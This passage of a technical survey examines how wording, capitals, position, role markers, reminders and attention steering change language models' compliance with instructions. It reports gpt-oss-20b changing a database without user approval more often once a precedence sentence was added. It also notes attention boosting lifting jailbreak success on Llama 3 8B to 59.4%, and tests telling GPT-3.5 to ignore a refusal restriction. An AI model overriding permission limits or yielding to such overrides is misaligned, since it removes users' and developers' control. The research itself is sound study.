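| Permission to act | 77% → 92% | 97% → 97% | 28% → 90% |

In the permission scenarios, the skill required an action that the memory prohibited. For example, the memory might prohibit changing a database without the user's approval, while the skill required changing it immediately if there was a problem. Before the sentence was added, gpt-oss-20b held back in 72% of these runs, in some cases perhaps because it asked the user for confirmation. Afterward it held back in only 10%, although the sentence didn't mention safety, permissions or irreversible actions.

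The model was arguably following the sentence as written, since "any" conflict includes conflicts about permission. But the person who writes such a sentence may have a different kind of conflict in mind. For example, a museum employee who wants to settle an argument about spelling might write that the style guide must take absolute precedence over everything. If the guide also says to name the curator of each exhibition, the employee has unintentionally cancelled a separate rule against naming staff.

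The sentence also made gpt-oss-20b less likely to point out that something was wrong. The model stopped and asked the user what to do in 31 of 155 runs without the sentence and 11 of 156 with it.

It isn't clear how much the emphasis contributed to these results. The added sentence contained a new rule as well as capitals and strong words, and Pandey didn't test a plain version such as "If the memory and the skill conflict, follow the skill," which might have worked just as well. Strong wording didn't guarantee compliance. With the added sentence, Llama 3.1 8B followed the skill slightly less often in conflicts about facts and procedures, though those two drops could be due to chance. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only 13 scenarios for each type of conflict.

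### Developers' advice on strong wording

Developers have begun to warn that forceful instructions can have too strong an effect. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are more responsive to the system message than earlier models. If a programmer wrote "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because an older model used the tool too rarely, these models may use it too often. Anthropic recommends "Use this tool when..." instead.

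OpenAI's *gpt 5 for coding cheatsheet* similarly tells programmers to avoid overly firm language. It quotes a prompt that orders the model to be "THOROUGH" as an example of what they might have written for other models. A version of the same tips on OpenAI's forum, *Prompting tips for coding with GPT-5*, warns that such language "can backfire" with GPT-5.

The experiments above tested whether a model follows an instruction at all. Here the problem is that the model follows it in situations where it shouldn't apply, which an ordinary compliance rate doesn't measure. Suppose the museum tells the model to check a database of lifts and ramps when a visitor asks about access. Stronger wording might make the model check the database for 99% of access questions instead of 90%, but also for 30% of other questions instead of 5%. A tester who looked only at access questions would consider this an improvement.

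Both companies base their advice on practical experience rather than published measurements, and both have since released newer models than the ones they name. Anthropic tells readers to recheck advice about a specific model before applying it to another. However, its guide describes a related problem with the more recent Claude Fable 5.1. A sample instruction against overusing lists and bold text, which includes "DO NOT" and "NEVER" in capitals, can make that model leave out formatting that the content needs. The capitals may not be the cause, because Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models and may not need the instruction.

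Several of the guide's other sample prompts still contain capitals, but its main alternative is to give a reason. Instead of "NEVER use ellipses", it suggests explaining that software will read the reply aloud and won't know how to pronounce them. Unlike capitals, a reason lets the model work out where the rule applies. It could also avoid other symbols that are hard to pronounce, and could keep the ellipses in a file that nobody will hear. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* lists another form of emphasis, repeating instructions, as an old habit and gives simple tool descriptions as its replacement.

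### When every rule is emphasised

No experiment described here shows whether a model follows its rules better, worse or just as well when every one of them is emphasised.

The attention formula shows why emphasising every rule could have different effects from emphasising one. The formula gives each word a weight by dividing its exp(s) by the total for all words. Suppose that, at some point in the reply, ten rules each receive 2% of the attention and the rest of the prompt receives 80%, and that emphasis doubles exp(s) for every word it touches. If the museum emphasises one rule, that rule's share rises to 4/102, or 3.9%, and each of the others falls slightly to 1.96%. If it emphasises all ten, each receives 4/120, or 3.3%. The rules still receive equal shares, but each now receives more attention relative to the rest of the prompt, such as the visitor's question.

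Dillitzer and colleagues found something similar when they put whole prompts in capitals. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correct answer's share of attention rose by 1.16 points, a little more than half the gain from capitalising the answer alone, so capitals had some effect even without contrast. But the results for alternating case show that attention is a poor guide to how a model uses a text, so this result doesn't show whether capitalising ten rules would improve compliance.

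A direct test would compare four versions of the same ten rules, with none in capitals, one in capitals, only the other nine in capitals, and all ten in capitals. Each rule would take a turn as the odd one out, and a program would check every rule separately. If a rule was followed less often when only the other nine were in capitals, and recovered when it was in capitals too, its contrast with the others would matter. If compliance with every rule rose when all ten were in capitals, emphasis would also help without contrast. The test would also need questions to which some rules don't apply, because a model that becomes more obedient overall may also start to apply rules where they don't belong.

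## Why presentation changes compliance

The usual explanation for these effects is that a model pays more attention to some parts of a prompt than to others. The argument has two premises:

- The way someone presents an instruction changes how much attention the model gives it.
- The amount of attention an instruction gets determines how strongly it shapes the reply.

If both are true, presentation changes compliance. But in everyday speech, "the model paid no attention to the rule" may mean only that the model broke it, which makes the explanation circular. The argument is informative only if attention means something a tester can measure separately from compliance, such as the weights the model computes for earlier tokens.

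### How reading from left to right favours early text

Most language models use causal masking, which means that the processing of each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The first token can therefore influence every position in the prompt, while the last can influence only its own.

This advantage grows with each layer. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, and each position gives equal weight to itself and everything before it. After one layer, the fourth position holds a quarter of each token, the third holds equal parts of tokens 1, 2 and 3, the second holds equal parts of tokens 1 and 2, and the first holds only token 1. In the second layer, the fourth position takes a quarter of what each position holds, so the first token's share there rises from 25% to 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 52%.

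Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, if the network's weights stay within certain limits.

Real models also have residual connections, which carry each position's own content past the attention step unchanged. If each layer takes half its output from attention and half from the residual connection, the last token regains its influence:

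| Share at the fourth position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, half residual | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The bottom row is a small U-shaped curve. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) extended this calculation to long prompts and many layers, and compared it with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network. Chowdhury measured how much a small change to each input token would alter the network's state at the last position. The measurements formed a U-shaped curve that closely matched the calculation. After training, the most influential positions had about 1,000 times as much influence as the least influential, up from about 100 times before.

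Position encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens, can further bias a model towards recent text, according to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026). The paper's calculation, which includes residual connections, came much closer to the influence measured in trained models than one based on attention alone.

These are tendencies, although Chowdhury describes them as guarantees. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) gives simple counterexamples. If the attention layers pass on no content, causal masking gives early tokens no advantage. If a network simply copies its input and training scores every position equally, residual connections don't favour the end.

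Chowdhury also cautions that influence differs from accuracy in finding a fact, and it differs even more from compliance with an instruction. The network's design can't explain all the results on conflicting instructions either. In WhoWins, Qwen3 8B usually followed the first of two instructions in one message but the later one when each had its own message. Causal masking works the same way in both cases. The difference is the markers between messages, and a model learns what those mean in training.

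In one experiment, Chowdhury joined 300-token extracts from different documents without separators. In the trained network, influence rose sharply at each boundary, with a smaller U-shaped curve between boundaries. The untrained network did not show this pattern. Message markers might divide a prompt in a similar way, but the experiment did not include any.

### How training produces both ends of the curve

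Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the label of one item in a list of eight. When the answer was equally likely to be at any position in the training lists, deeper networks favoured early items more. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve only when the network had position encodings and the answer in training was always first or last. A network with causal masking but no position encodings learned to favour only the first position, even though the answers in training were at both ends.

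Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. In one task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In another, it had to repeat only the last one to seven words. A third task combined the two.

Models trained to repeat the last few words showed a recency effect, as expected, since every answer included the last word but only seven-word answers included the seventh from the end. Models trained to repeat the whole list recalled nearly all of it but tended to start with the first word, although every word mattered equally. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models' accuracy followed a U-shaped curve. Llama 3.2 1B still recalled almost everything but now began its answers at either end of the list.

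The researchers gave the task to two other kinds of network to find out why it produces primacy even though it treats all words equally. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a running summary, also showed primacy. T5, whose encoder processes each word in the context of the whole list, recalled all parts of the list about equally well and was about equally likely to begin recall at any position. This suggests that reading in one direction contributes to primacy, although the networks also differ in other ways.

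Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, found a primacy effect in a network without attention. A state-space model compresses what it has read into a fixed number of values, which it updates with each new item. Morita gave the model lists of up to 256 numbers and then asked whether particular numbers had been in the list. The model was most accurate for numbers from the beginning of the list.

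Morita also tested an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, and it was equally accurate on all parts of the list, so reading from left to right is not enough to produce primacy. The recurrent network in the other study may have differed because it had to write out the whole list, while Morita's only had to recognise numbers. His results also show that a tester can't infer an attention bias from primacy alone.

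There is direct evidence, however, that attention plays a part in GPT-2. These models often give the first token a very large share of attention whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention layers where this pattern was strongest. The GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve on the combined task, while recall of only the last few words barely changed. The intervention was crude because it disrupted whole layers, and it lowered GPT-2's recall throughout the list.

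The text that models learn from may matter too. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, found that GPT-J, a 2021 model, recalled facts such as "Paul has a guitar" better when they came near the beginning or end than in the middle. He argues that the model learned this pattern from human writing, which people structure to suit their own memories. The Pythia models, a family of open models in several sizes, all showed primacy (better recall of early facts), but only some showed recency (better recall of late facts). Recency was more consistent in earlier versions of the same models, which were trained differently.

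Position can therefore affect how much a piece of text influences a model, partly through attention. Capital letters also increased a passage's share of attention in Qwen2.5 7B, so the first premise holds for at least some kinds of presentation.

### Does more attention mean more compliance?

In most current models, attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another, so an instruction that got no attention could not affect the reply. This doesn't mean that more attention always gives an instruction more effect.

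A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little, because its contribution also depends on the length of its content vector. Suppose one rule has a weight of 0.8 and a content vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. The first contributes 0.08 and the second 0.4, which is five times as much. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore include the vector's length in their calculations for some models.

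The experiments also count against a simple link between attention and performance. Alternating capitals drew more attention to the correct answer but lowered accuracy, and giving an instruction a fixed share of influence helped Gemma 2 27B but hurt Gemma 7B.

Zeng and colleagues offer the most direct evidence in favour of the second premise. They measured how much Llama 3 8B's replies depended on each constraint in a list. For a token x in the prompt and a token y in the reply, they defined importance as:

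I(x,y) = p(y | all earlier text) − p(y | all earlier text except x)

Each score is the drop in the model's probability for reply token y when prompt token x is missing. Calculating this for every pair of tokens would take too long, so the researchers estimated it from gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in x. They scaled the scores for each reply token, added them over a constraint's tokens and averaged the totals over the reply.

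Constraints had the most total importance when they were listed from hard to easy, which was also the order that gave the best compliance. Six of the eight constraint types were most important in that order. The other two, content constraints and constraints on how the reply starts and ends, were also the two that the model followed less often in that order. When hard and easy constraints were mixed, every position in the list, including the middle, had similar importance.

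The paper calls this measure attention, but it estimates how much an instruction influences the reply, which partly depends on whether the model complies. Suppose a system message tells the model to answer in French. If the model complies, almost every word of the reply depends on that rule, so the rule gets a high score. If the model answers in English, removing the rule would change little, so the score is low. The rule could therefore score highly because the model followed it, whatever the reason.

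A model can also meet a rule that has a low score, if it would have met the rule by default. So Zeng and colleagues' results show that influence and compliance tend to change together when the order changes, but not that greater attention caused better compliance.

### When earlier text gets in the way

A model can also fail because the prompt contains several similar items and it uses the wrong one. Psychologists call this interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested it by giving models a stream of updates such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: ruler". Each of the 46 categories had 3 to 400 successive values, and the model had to give the latest value for each category.

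Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category. Accuracy also fell when the researchers added more updates but kept the prompt the same length. It fell less in larger models, but a larger context window made no significant difference. Telling a model to ignore the earlier values helped only slightly.

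*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared how well 39 models recalled the first value and the latest one, and likewise found a systematic primacy bias.

Interference can still work through attention. Suppose a model gives the latest value 20 times as much weight as each earlier value in the same category. The latest value gets 20/21 (95%) of the combined weight when there are two values, 20/39 (51%) when there are 20, and 20/219 (9%) when there are 200. Its share falls only because there are more earlier values.

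Unlike an explanation based on position alone, this account predicts that similar text does more harm than unrelated text. Janik found this in GPT-J. Putting new facts about the same people between the original facts and the question lowered recall much more than repeating "Humpty Dumpty" for about the same length. The new facts also eliminated the model's better recall of the most recent original facts.

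If the same holds for instructions, an old word limit should interfere with a new one more than an old rule about opening hours does. The evidence so far is mixed. In SEQUOR, compliance recovered fully each time a new constraint replaced the old one, but then often fell faster than before. SEQUOR had only four replacements, compared with hundreds of updates in Wang and Sun's test, so interference may become serious only when a prompt contains many outdated rules.

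### Learning the wrong sign of authority

Developers train models to prioritise the system message, but in training examples that message usually comes first and contains certain kinds of task. A model can therefore do well in training by favouring early text, or those tasks, without learning what the role markers mean.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found both shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task and the user message contained text to work on. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's replies stayed largely the same. The model seemed to recognise instructions by the kind of task they described.

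Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem, but the model then relied on closeness to the start of the prompt. Putting a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main task in the system message made the model much less likely to give that task priority. The same sentences did less harm when they came after the task.

To separate distance from meaning, Wang and colleagues then changed only the position numbers that mark where each token is. This made the main task appear further from the start without changing the words or their order, and the model again gave it less priority. This shows that position itself caused the drop in priority, at least in a model with this training.

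Training can also reduce a model's sensitivity to role. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 system messages that told it to refuse certain requests, then added a sentence telling it to ignore that restriction, in either the user message or the system message. Only the developer, who writes the system message, has the authority to lift the restriction. Before extra training on ranking sources, the model refused in 100% of replies when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. After the training, it refused in 99.8% and 99.2% of replies, almost regardless of who wrote the sentence.

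Such shortcuts could explain why some models give so little weight to the system role itself. This explanation is compatible with the attention account, because a model could use attention to carry out whatever shortcut it has learned. The shortcuts explain where the preference comes from, and show that it need not be a fixed result of the network's design.

### Predicting the winner from inside the model

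Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for signs of whether its reply would follow the system message or the user when the two conflicted. The model followed the system message in only 10% of their conflicts. They used a probe, a simple classifier that makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the model's activations, which are the numbers it holds for every token after each layer.

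The best probe used activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the reply would follow the system or the user. Its balanced accuracy was 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of reply, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier given only the conflict, the wording styles and which side had which constraint scored 0.80.

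The 17-point gap may overstate what the activations add. The simpler classifier adds up a separate effect for each feature, so it can't represent a preference that depends on a combination of them. Suppose the model prefers plain English to JSON. It will then follow the system instruction if that instruction is to use plain English, but not if it is to use JSON. To predict this, a classifier has to combine the type of conflict with which side has which constraint. A classifier that included such combinations might score well above 0.80.

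Probes also reached 0.95 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.93 on gpt-oss-20b. But the best scores came from tokens in the reply, the last one for Qwen and the first for gpt-oss, so the probes may partly have been reading what the model had already written. In both models, a probe trained on one category of conflict performed close to chance on others, which suggests that no single signal represents "the system wins".

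### Changing the winner from inside

Even an accurate probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested this with steering, which changes the activations while the model writes. Steering replaces h, the list of activations at a given layer, with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. If more replies then follow the system message, adding v caused the increase.

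They tested four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and starting with "Hello" or "Greetings". Each side of each conflict took a turn in the system message. They left out broken replies, such as endless repetition, and counted how many of the rest followed the system:

| Direction added at layer 12 | Replies that followed the system |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
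| Probe for one conflict, strength 5 | 11% to 26% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 39.5% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 53.0% |
| Direction that best separates the outcomes | 15.6% |

Changing activations along the direction that best predicted which instruction would win had little effect on which one won. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose activation A differs by 10 on average between the two outcomes, with a standard deviation of 10, while activation B differs by only 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the two vary independently, this kind of probe weights each by its difference divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 0.1 and B a weight of 1,000. B is an excellent predictor, but if later layers respond mainly to A, changing B will have little effect on the outcome.

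The effect of the averaged direction varied with the type of constraint. For lists and greetings, it made the model follow the system message whichever constraint the message contained, but for JSON and tense it worked for only one of the two constraints. With JSON, replies followed the system message when it required plain English but almost never when it required JSON. In the JSON and tense conflicts, the direction may have pushed the model towards a particular kind of text rather than towards following the system message.

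Some successes were also doubtful. In one case, the system required the present tense, but steering made the model write in the future tense. The checking program accepted the reply because it looked mainly for past-tense verbs.

The steering results show that changing Llama 3.1 8B's activations can make it follow system instructions that it would otherwise ignore. But they don't show that the steering direction determines whether the model complies without steering, or that order and role affect compliance by shifting activations along that direction.

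A further experiment could test that link by moving an instruction from the end of a prompt to the start, measuring how far the activations shift along the steering direction, and then canceling only that shift. If the effect of order disappeared, the shift would be part of its cause. The same method would work for attention, by restoring the original attention weights after the move and checking whether compliance returned to its earlier level.

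## What corrects the distortions

A remedy can make a model follow one instruction more often without making it less sensitive to how instructions are presented. Suppose the museum's model follows the first rule in its list in 95% of replies and the last rule in 80%, and the museum tries two remedies.

| | First rule | Last rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Repeat the whole list at the end of the prompt | 97% | 95% | 96% |
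| Repeat only the last rule | 88% | 96% | 92% |

Both remedies raise average compliance, but only the first makes compliance depend less on position. With the second, the model neglects the first rule instead. That may suit the museum if the last rule matters most, but the model may then follow the rules on opening hours or word limit less often.

To tell these outcomes apart, a tester has to measure every rule in several positions, with and without the remedy. Most of the experiments below measured only the instruction the remedy was meant to help. When instructions conflict, the remedy should help the instruction that the agreed ranking favours. The harm to look for is that the model stops meeting other requests it could still have met.

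### Reminders

Copying all the instructions to the end of the prompt raised compliance by 22 points in MMMT-IF. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* tested a shorter reminder, with a formatting instruction and up to five arithmetic problems in the same prompt. The instruction appeared under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", and the prompt ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." The last line points back to the instruction without repeating it. With five problems, compliance was:

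| Model | Instruction in ordinary text | With heading and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 66.7% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.4% | 98.1% |

These gains overstate the reminder's effect. In the ordinary version, the model also had to complete the writing task that the formatting instruction came from, such as an essay. The version with the reminder left that task out, so the models had less to do. This may be why they often complied more with the formatting instruction when given the reminder and the arithmetic than when given the writing task alone.

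On a single arithmetic problem, adding the formatting instruction and reminder lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9%, DeepSeek-V3.1's from 87.8% to 84.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 94.4% to 83.3%. Some of this drop probably comes from having to format the answer at all, and the published accuracy figures don't separate that effect from the reminder's. The paper also reports a larger drop for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but that compares one problem without formatting to three problems with it.

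Reminders also work unevenly in conversations. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models developed an idea over several turns and had to keep to the user's original brief. Reminding them of the brief after the second and fourth turns cut Qwen3 235B's violation rate from 55.4% to 36.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 98.7% to 86.8%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate barely changed, from 93.4% to 92.1%, and Gemini Pro's stayed at 25.0%.

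The figure for Sonnet partly reflects final replies that hit a length limit. Among complete replies, its violations fell from 26 of 26 to 11 of 20. If the models had lost access to the brief, restating it should have removed most violations in every model. Where it didn't, the model probably still had access to the brief but gave it too little weight.

### Stating the ranking

Another simple remedy is to tell the model which source takes priority. In IHEval, Zhang and colleagues added a guideline to the start of the system message that ranked system messages first, then the user's current message, then the conversation history and tool outputs. The guideline made no noticeable difference overall. Llama 3.1 70B's average score when instructions conflicted rose from 14.0 to 17.1, but GPT-4o's score fell from 71.7 to 65.7 on language tasks such as extracting verbs and from 63.2 to 56.0 on tasks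 with tools.

The guideline is itself a system instruction, so a model that tends to ignore the system message when a user contradicts it may ignore the guideline for the same reason.

Geng and colleagues had more success when they also numbered the constraints. They put two conflicting constraints in the user message, and the system message told the model to follow the first. In the numbered version, the constraints carried the labels "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2", and the system message told the model to follow Constraint 1 over Constraint 2. The table shows how often models followed the favoured constraint:

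| Model | Separate messages, no ranking stated | One message, ranking stated | One message, ranking stated, numbered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.1% | 16.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 33.0% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 44.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 42.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 36.6% | 71.4% |

Claude's rise from 20.3% to 76.8% combines three changes, because the first column splits the two constraints between the system and user messages. To judge numbering fairly, compare the last two columns, where it added 17 to 43 points. Moving the ranking statement to the user message worked about as well as numbering, or better.

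In the published examples, the favoured constraint also comes first, so a bias toward whichever constraint comes first would raise the same scores. A tester could check for this by telling the model to follow Constraint 2 over Constraint 1. If Claude's compliance with the favoured constraint stayed near 77%, it would be applying the ranking regardless of order.

The museum can number its own rules in advance, but it can number a visitor's instructions only if its software finds and labels them before they reach the model.

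Stricter wording can make a model more likely to follow an instruction, but it helps little if the conflicting instruction is strict too. In IHEval's text-generation task, the 13 models scored 28.3 on average when both the main and the conflicting instruction had mild wording. Making only the main instruction strict raised the score to 50.6, and making only the conflicting one strict lowered it to 10.4. With both strict, the score was 24.5. The strict versions also ruled out any other output, so they changed the content as well as the tone.

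### Priority numbers and reasoning mode

When Laddha and colleagues numbered conflicting instructions by priority in WhoWins, reasoning mode made the larger Qwen models much better at applying the ranking. These are the shares of decided replies that followed it:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.3% | 77.4% |
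| Qwen3.5 2B | 53.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 75.7% | 95.4% |

The improvement appeared in every Qwen 3 model from 4 billion parameters up and every Qwen 3.5 model from 2 billion up. The gpt-oss models, which always reason, applied the rule in 91.5% and 94.3% of decided replies. Even so, no model in either mode followed the order of just two levels in 95% of *usable* replies, which include those where the model carried out neither option. Developers can't rely on numbers alone to get the top-ranked instruction carried out every time.

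Reasoning helped much less when the prompt gave no ranking. It weakened the first instruction's advantage within one message in most Qwen models but didn't remove it in any. It also didn't reliably strengthen the system message. When the operator's policy came first in that message, turning reasoning on made the policy win 1 to 13 points more often in four of the five Qwen 3 models but less often in five of the seven Qwen 3.5 models. This is consistent with reasoning helping a model apply a ranking it has been given, such as by working out that 1 comes before 3, but not helping it decide which instruction should win when the prompt contains no rule for that.

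Reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary prompts with prompts that asked models to reason step by step before answering. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models followed fewer constraints when they reasoned first. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%. On a second test with more complicated instructions, reasoning lowered every model's score.

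The researchers read the replies and found that reasoning helped models produce valid JSON or use a rare letter a set number of times. Reasoning hurt when models focused on planning the content and neglected a word limit, or when they added a helpful explanation that broke a rule, such as an English note in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

They also found that when models reasoned first, they gave the constraints less attention while writing the answer. Some of that drop is expected, because attention weights add up to one and the reasoning adds text that shares them. The drop therefore doesn't show by itself that lost attention caused the failures.

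WhoWins and IFEval test different skills. In WhoWins, the difficulty is mostly in using priority numbers to work out which instruction counts, and following that instruction is then easy. In IFEval, it is clear which instructions count, and the model has to follow all of them while it writes. The tests also made models reason in different ways, and several of the models in *When Thinking Fails* had no special training in reasoning. When Li and colleagues compared models with closely related versions built to reason, the reasoning versions scored only slightly lower on IFEval, by 0.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 1.9 points for DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3.

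One remedy was a classifier that decides, for each prompt, whether the model should reason. It brought Llama 3 8B's IFEval score back up to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% the model scored without reasoning. For most of the models, leaving reasoning off would have worked at least as well on IFEval.

### Checking and revising the reply

A model can also write a draft, check it against the instructions and revise it. The revision can fix a failure to follow any of the instructions, so this method isn't designed to favour one over the others.

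In *When Thinking Fails*, the best remedy for several models was self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own reasoning and answer. With it, Qwen2.5 7B scored 74.3% on IFEval, compared with 57.7% for reasoning alone and 63.6% for an ordinary reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87.6%, about a point above its ordinary score. The small Llama 3.2 1B fell from 40.7% to 34.9%, perhaps because checking a reply was too hard for it.

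Elder and colleagues used their lists of two to ten instructions to test several ways of revising a model's draft. The most effective method generated five rewrites of each draft, had a model judge how many instructions each one followed, and kept the best. With ten instructions, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's compliance from 66% to 70%. With two instructions, the largest gain for any of the five models was 7 points.

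The judge was the weakest part of the method and was right only 73% of the time. When a program chose among the rewrites instead, compliance rose to about 75%, so the model had often written a better version that the judge failed to pick. In a simpler version of the method, telling the model what was wrong with its draft slightly reduced the gain.

Revision takes more computation and can damage the answer. In the worst case, with ten instructions, 7 of 538 replies that had addressed the user's question no longer did so after revision. The published gains are averages over all the instructions, so they don't show whether revision especially helps instructions in weak positions. These five models had shown no consistent position effect before revision.

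### Boosting attention to an instruction

Someone who runs an open model can also change its attention weights directly while it writes. In the attention formula, adding a constant B to the score s of every token in an instruction multiplies each of those tokens' exp(s) by e^B, which can be called M. If the instruction had a share p of the attention, its new share is:

p′ = Mp / (Mp + 1 − p)

If an instruction has 5% of the attention and M = 10, its share rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%. The share for the rest of the prompt drops from 95% to about 66%.

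Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, proposed this method under the name InstABoost and compared it with two earlier ones. PASTA reduces the weight of everything outside the instruction, but only in selected *attention heads*, the parallel attention calculations within each layer. SpotLight works in all heads and boosts an instruction only if its share is below a target. The last two columns apply their formulas to an instruction that starts with 5% or 40% of the attention:

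| Method | What it changes | 5% becomes | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Multiplies exp(s) for all other text by 0.01 in selected heads | 84% | 99% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | Multiplies exp(s) for the instruction by 30% divided by its current share, if below target | 24% | 40% |
| InstABoost, M = 10 | Multiplies exp(s) for the instruction by 10 in every head | 34% | 87% |

SpotLight falls short of its 30% target in this example because the weights must be rescaled to add up to one after the boost.

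The researchers tested all three on Llama 3 8B with 15 tasks, such as answering in a sad tone. Success rates by type of task were:

| Task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Question answering | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
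| Jailbreak | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |

The last row is a success only for the person steering the model. Jailbreaks try to get a model past its safety training, and boosting the instruction made them work more than half the time. Attention boosting strengthens whatever instruction someone selects, whether or not it should take priority.

It can also make a model stray from the question. With SpotLight set to a high target, the model was asked how it defined art, and it described its own sadness without discussing art. InstABoost kept the answer relevant even at M = 19, though the writing became less fluent.

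The theory behind InstABoost shows why some loss is hard to avoid. In a simplified model, m instruction rules and k other pieces of text compete to influence the next step of the reply. After boosting, the other text has to push harder to override the instruction, by a factor of:

(mM + k) / (m + k)

With one instruction, nine other pieces of text and M = 10, the factor is 19/10, or 1.9. But the weight of each of those nine pieces also falls by that factor, from 1/10 to 1/19. This is useful when the piece is an attempt to override the museum's rule, but when it is the visitor's question, the question has less influence on the model's answer.

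Boosting a whole list equally doesn't change the balance of attention within it. Suppose the museum's first rule gets 4% of the attention and its last gets 1%. With M = 10 for both, they get about 28% and 7%, so the first still gets four times as much as the last. Compliance might still even out if 7% is enough for the model to follow the last rule. Guardieiro and colleagues boosted one instruction at a time, so their results don't show what happens when a whole list is boosted.

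### A faster method, and what it did to the U-shaped curve

PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, which efficient software avoids storing. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoided the problem with a method called SEKA, which acts before the model calculates the weights. An attention score comes from comparing a *query* vector, which represents what the current token is looking for, with a *key* vector for each earlier token. SEKA changes the key k of each highlighted token to:

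k′ = k + gPk

P picks out the part of the key that lies along certain directions, and g sets how much to amplify it. The researchers found these directions by comparing a passage's keys when it was paired with a question answerable from the passage and when it was paired with one that wasn't. They used SEKA only in heads where the keys differed clearly between the two cases. Unlike InstABoost's constant, SEKA's change to the score depends on the query, so a highlighted token gains most when the query aligns with those directions.

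On Qwen3 8B, SEKA added 0.03 seconds to a reply that normally took 0.55, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds. In one test, the model had to rewrite a biography with "they" in place of "he" and "she" and name the person's occupation. The scores were:

| Model | No steering | Asterisks around the instruction | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.9 | 95.8 | 68.5 | 97.7 |
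| Qwen3 4B | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 98.4 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 98.7 |

SEKA helped most where the model had struggled. For three of the four models, bolding the instruction with asterisks worked about as well and needed no access to the model's internals. SEKA's results depend heavily on the choice of heads and directions. With random directions in all heads, Qwen3 4B's score fell to 42.0.

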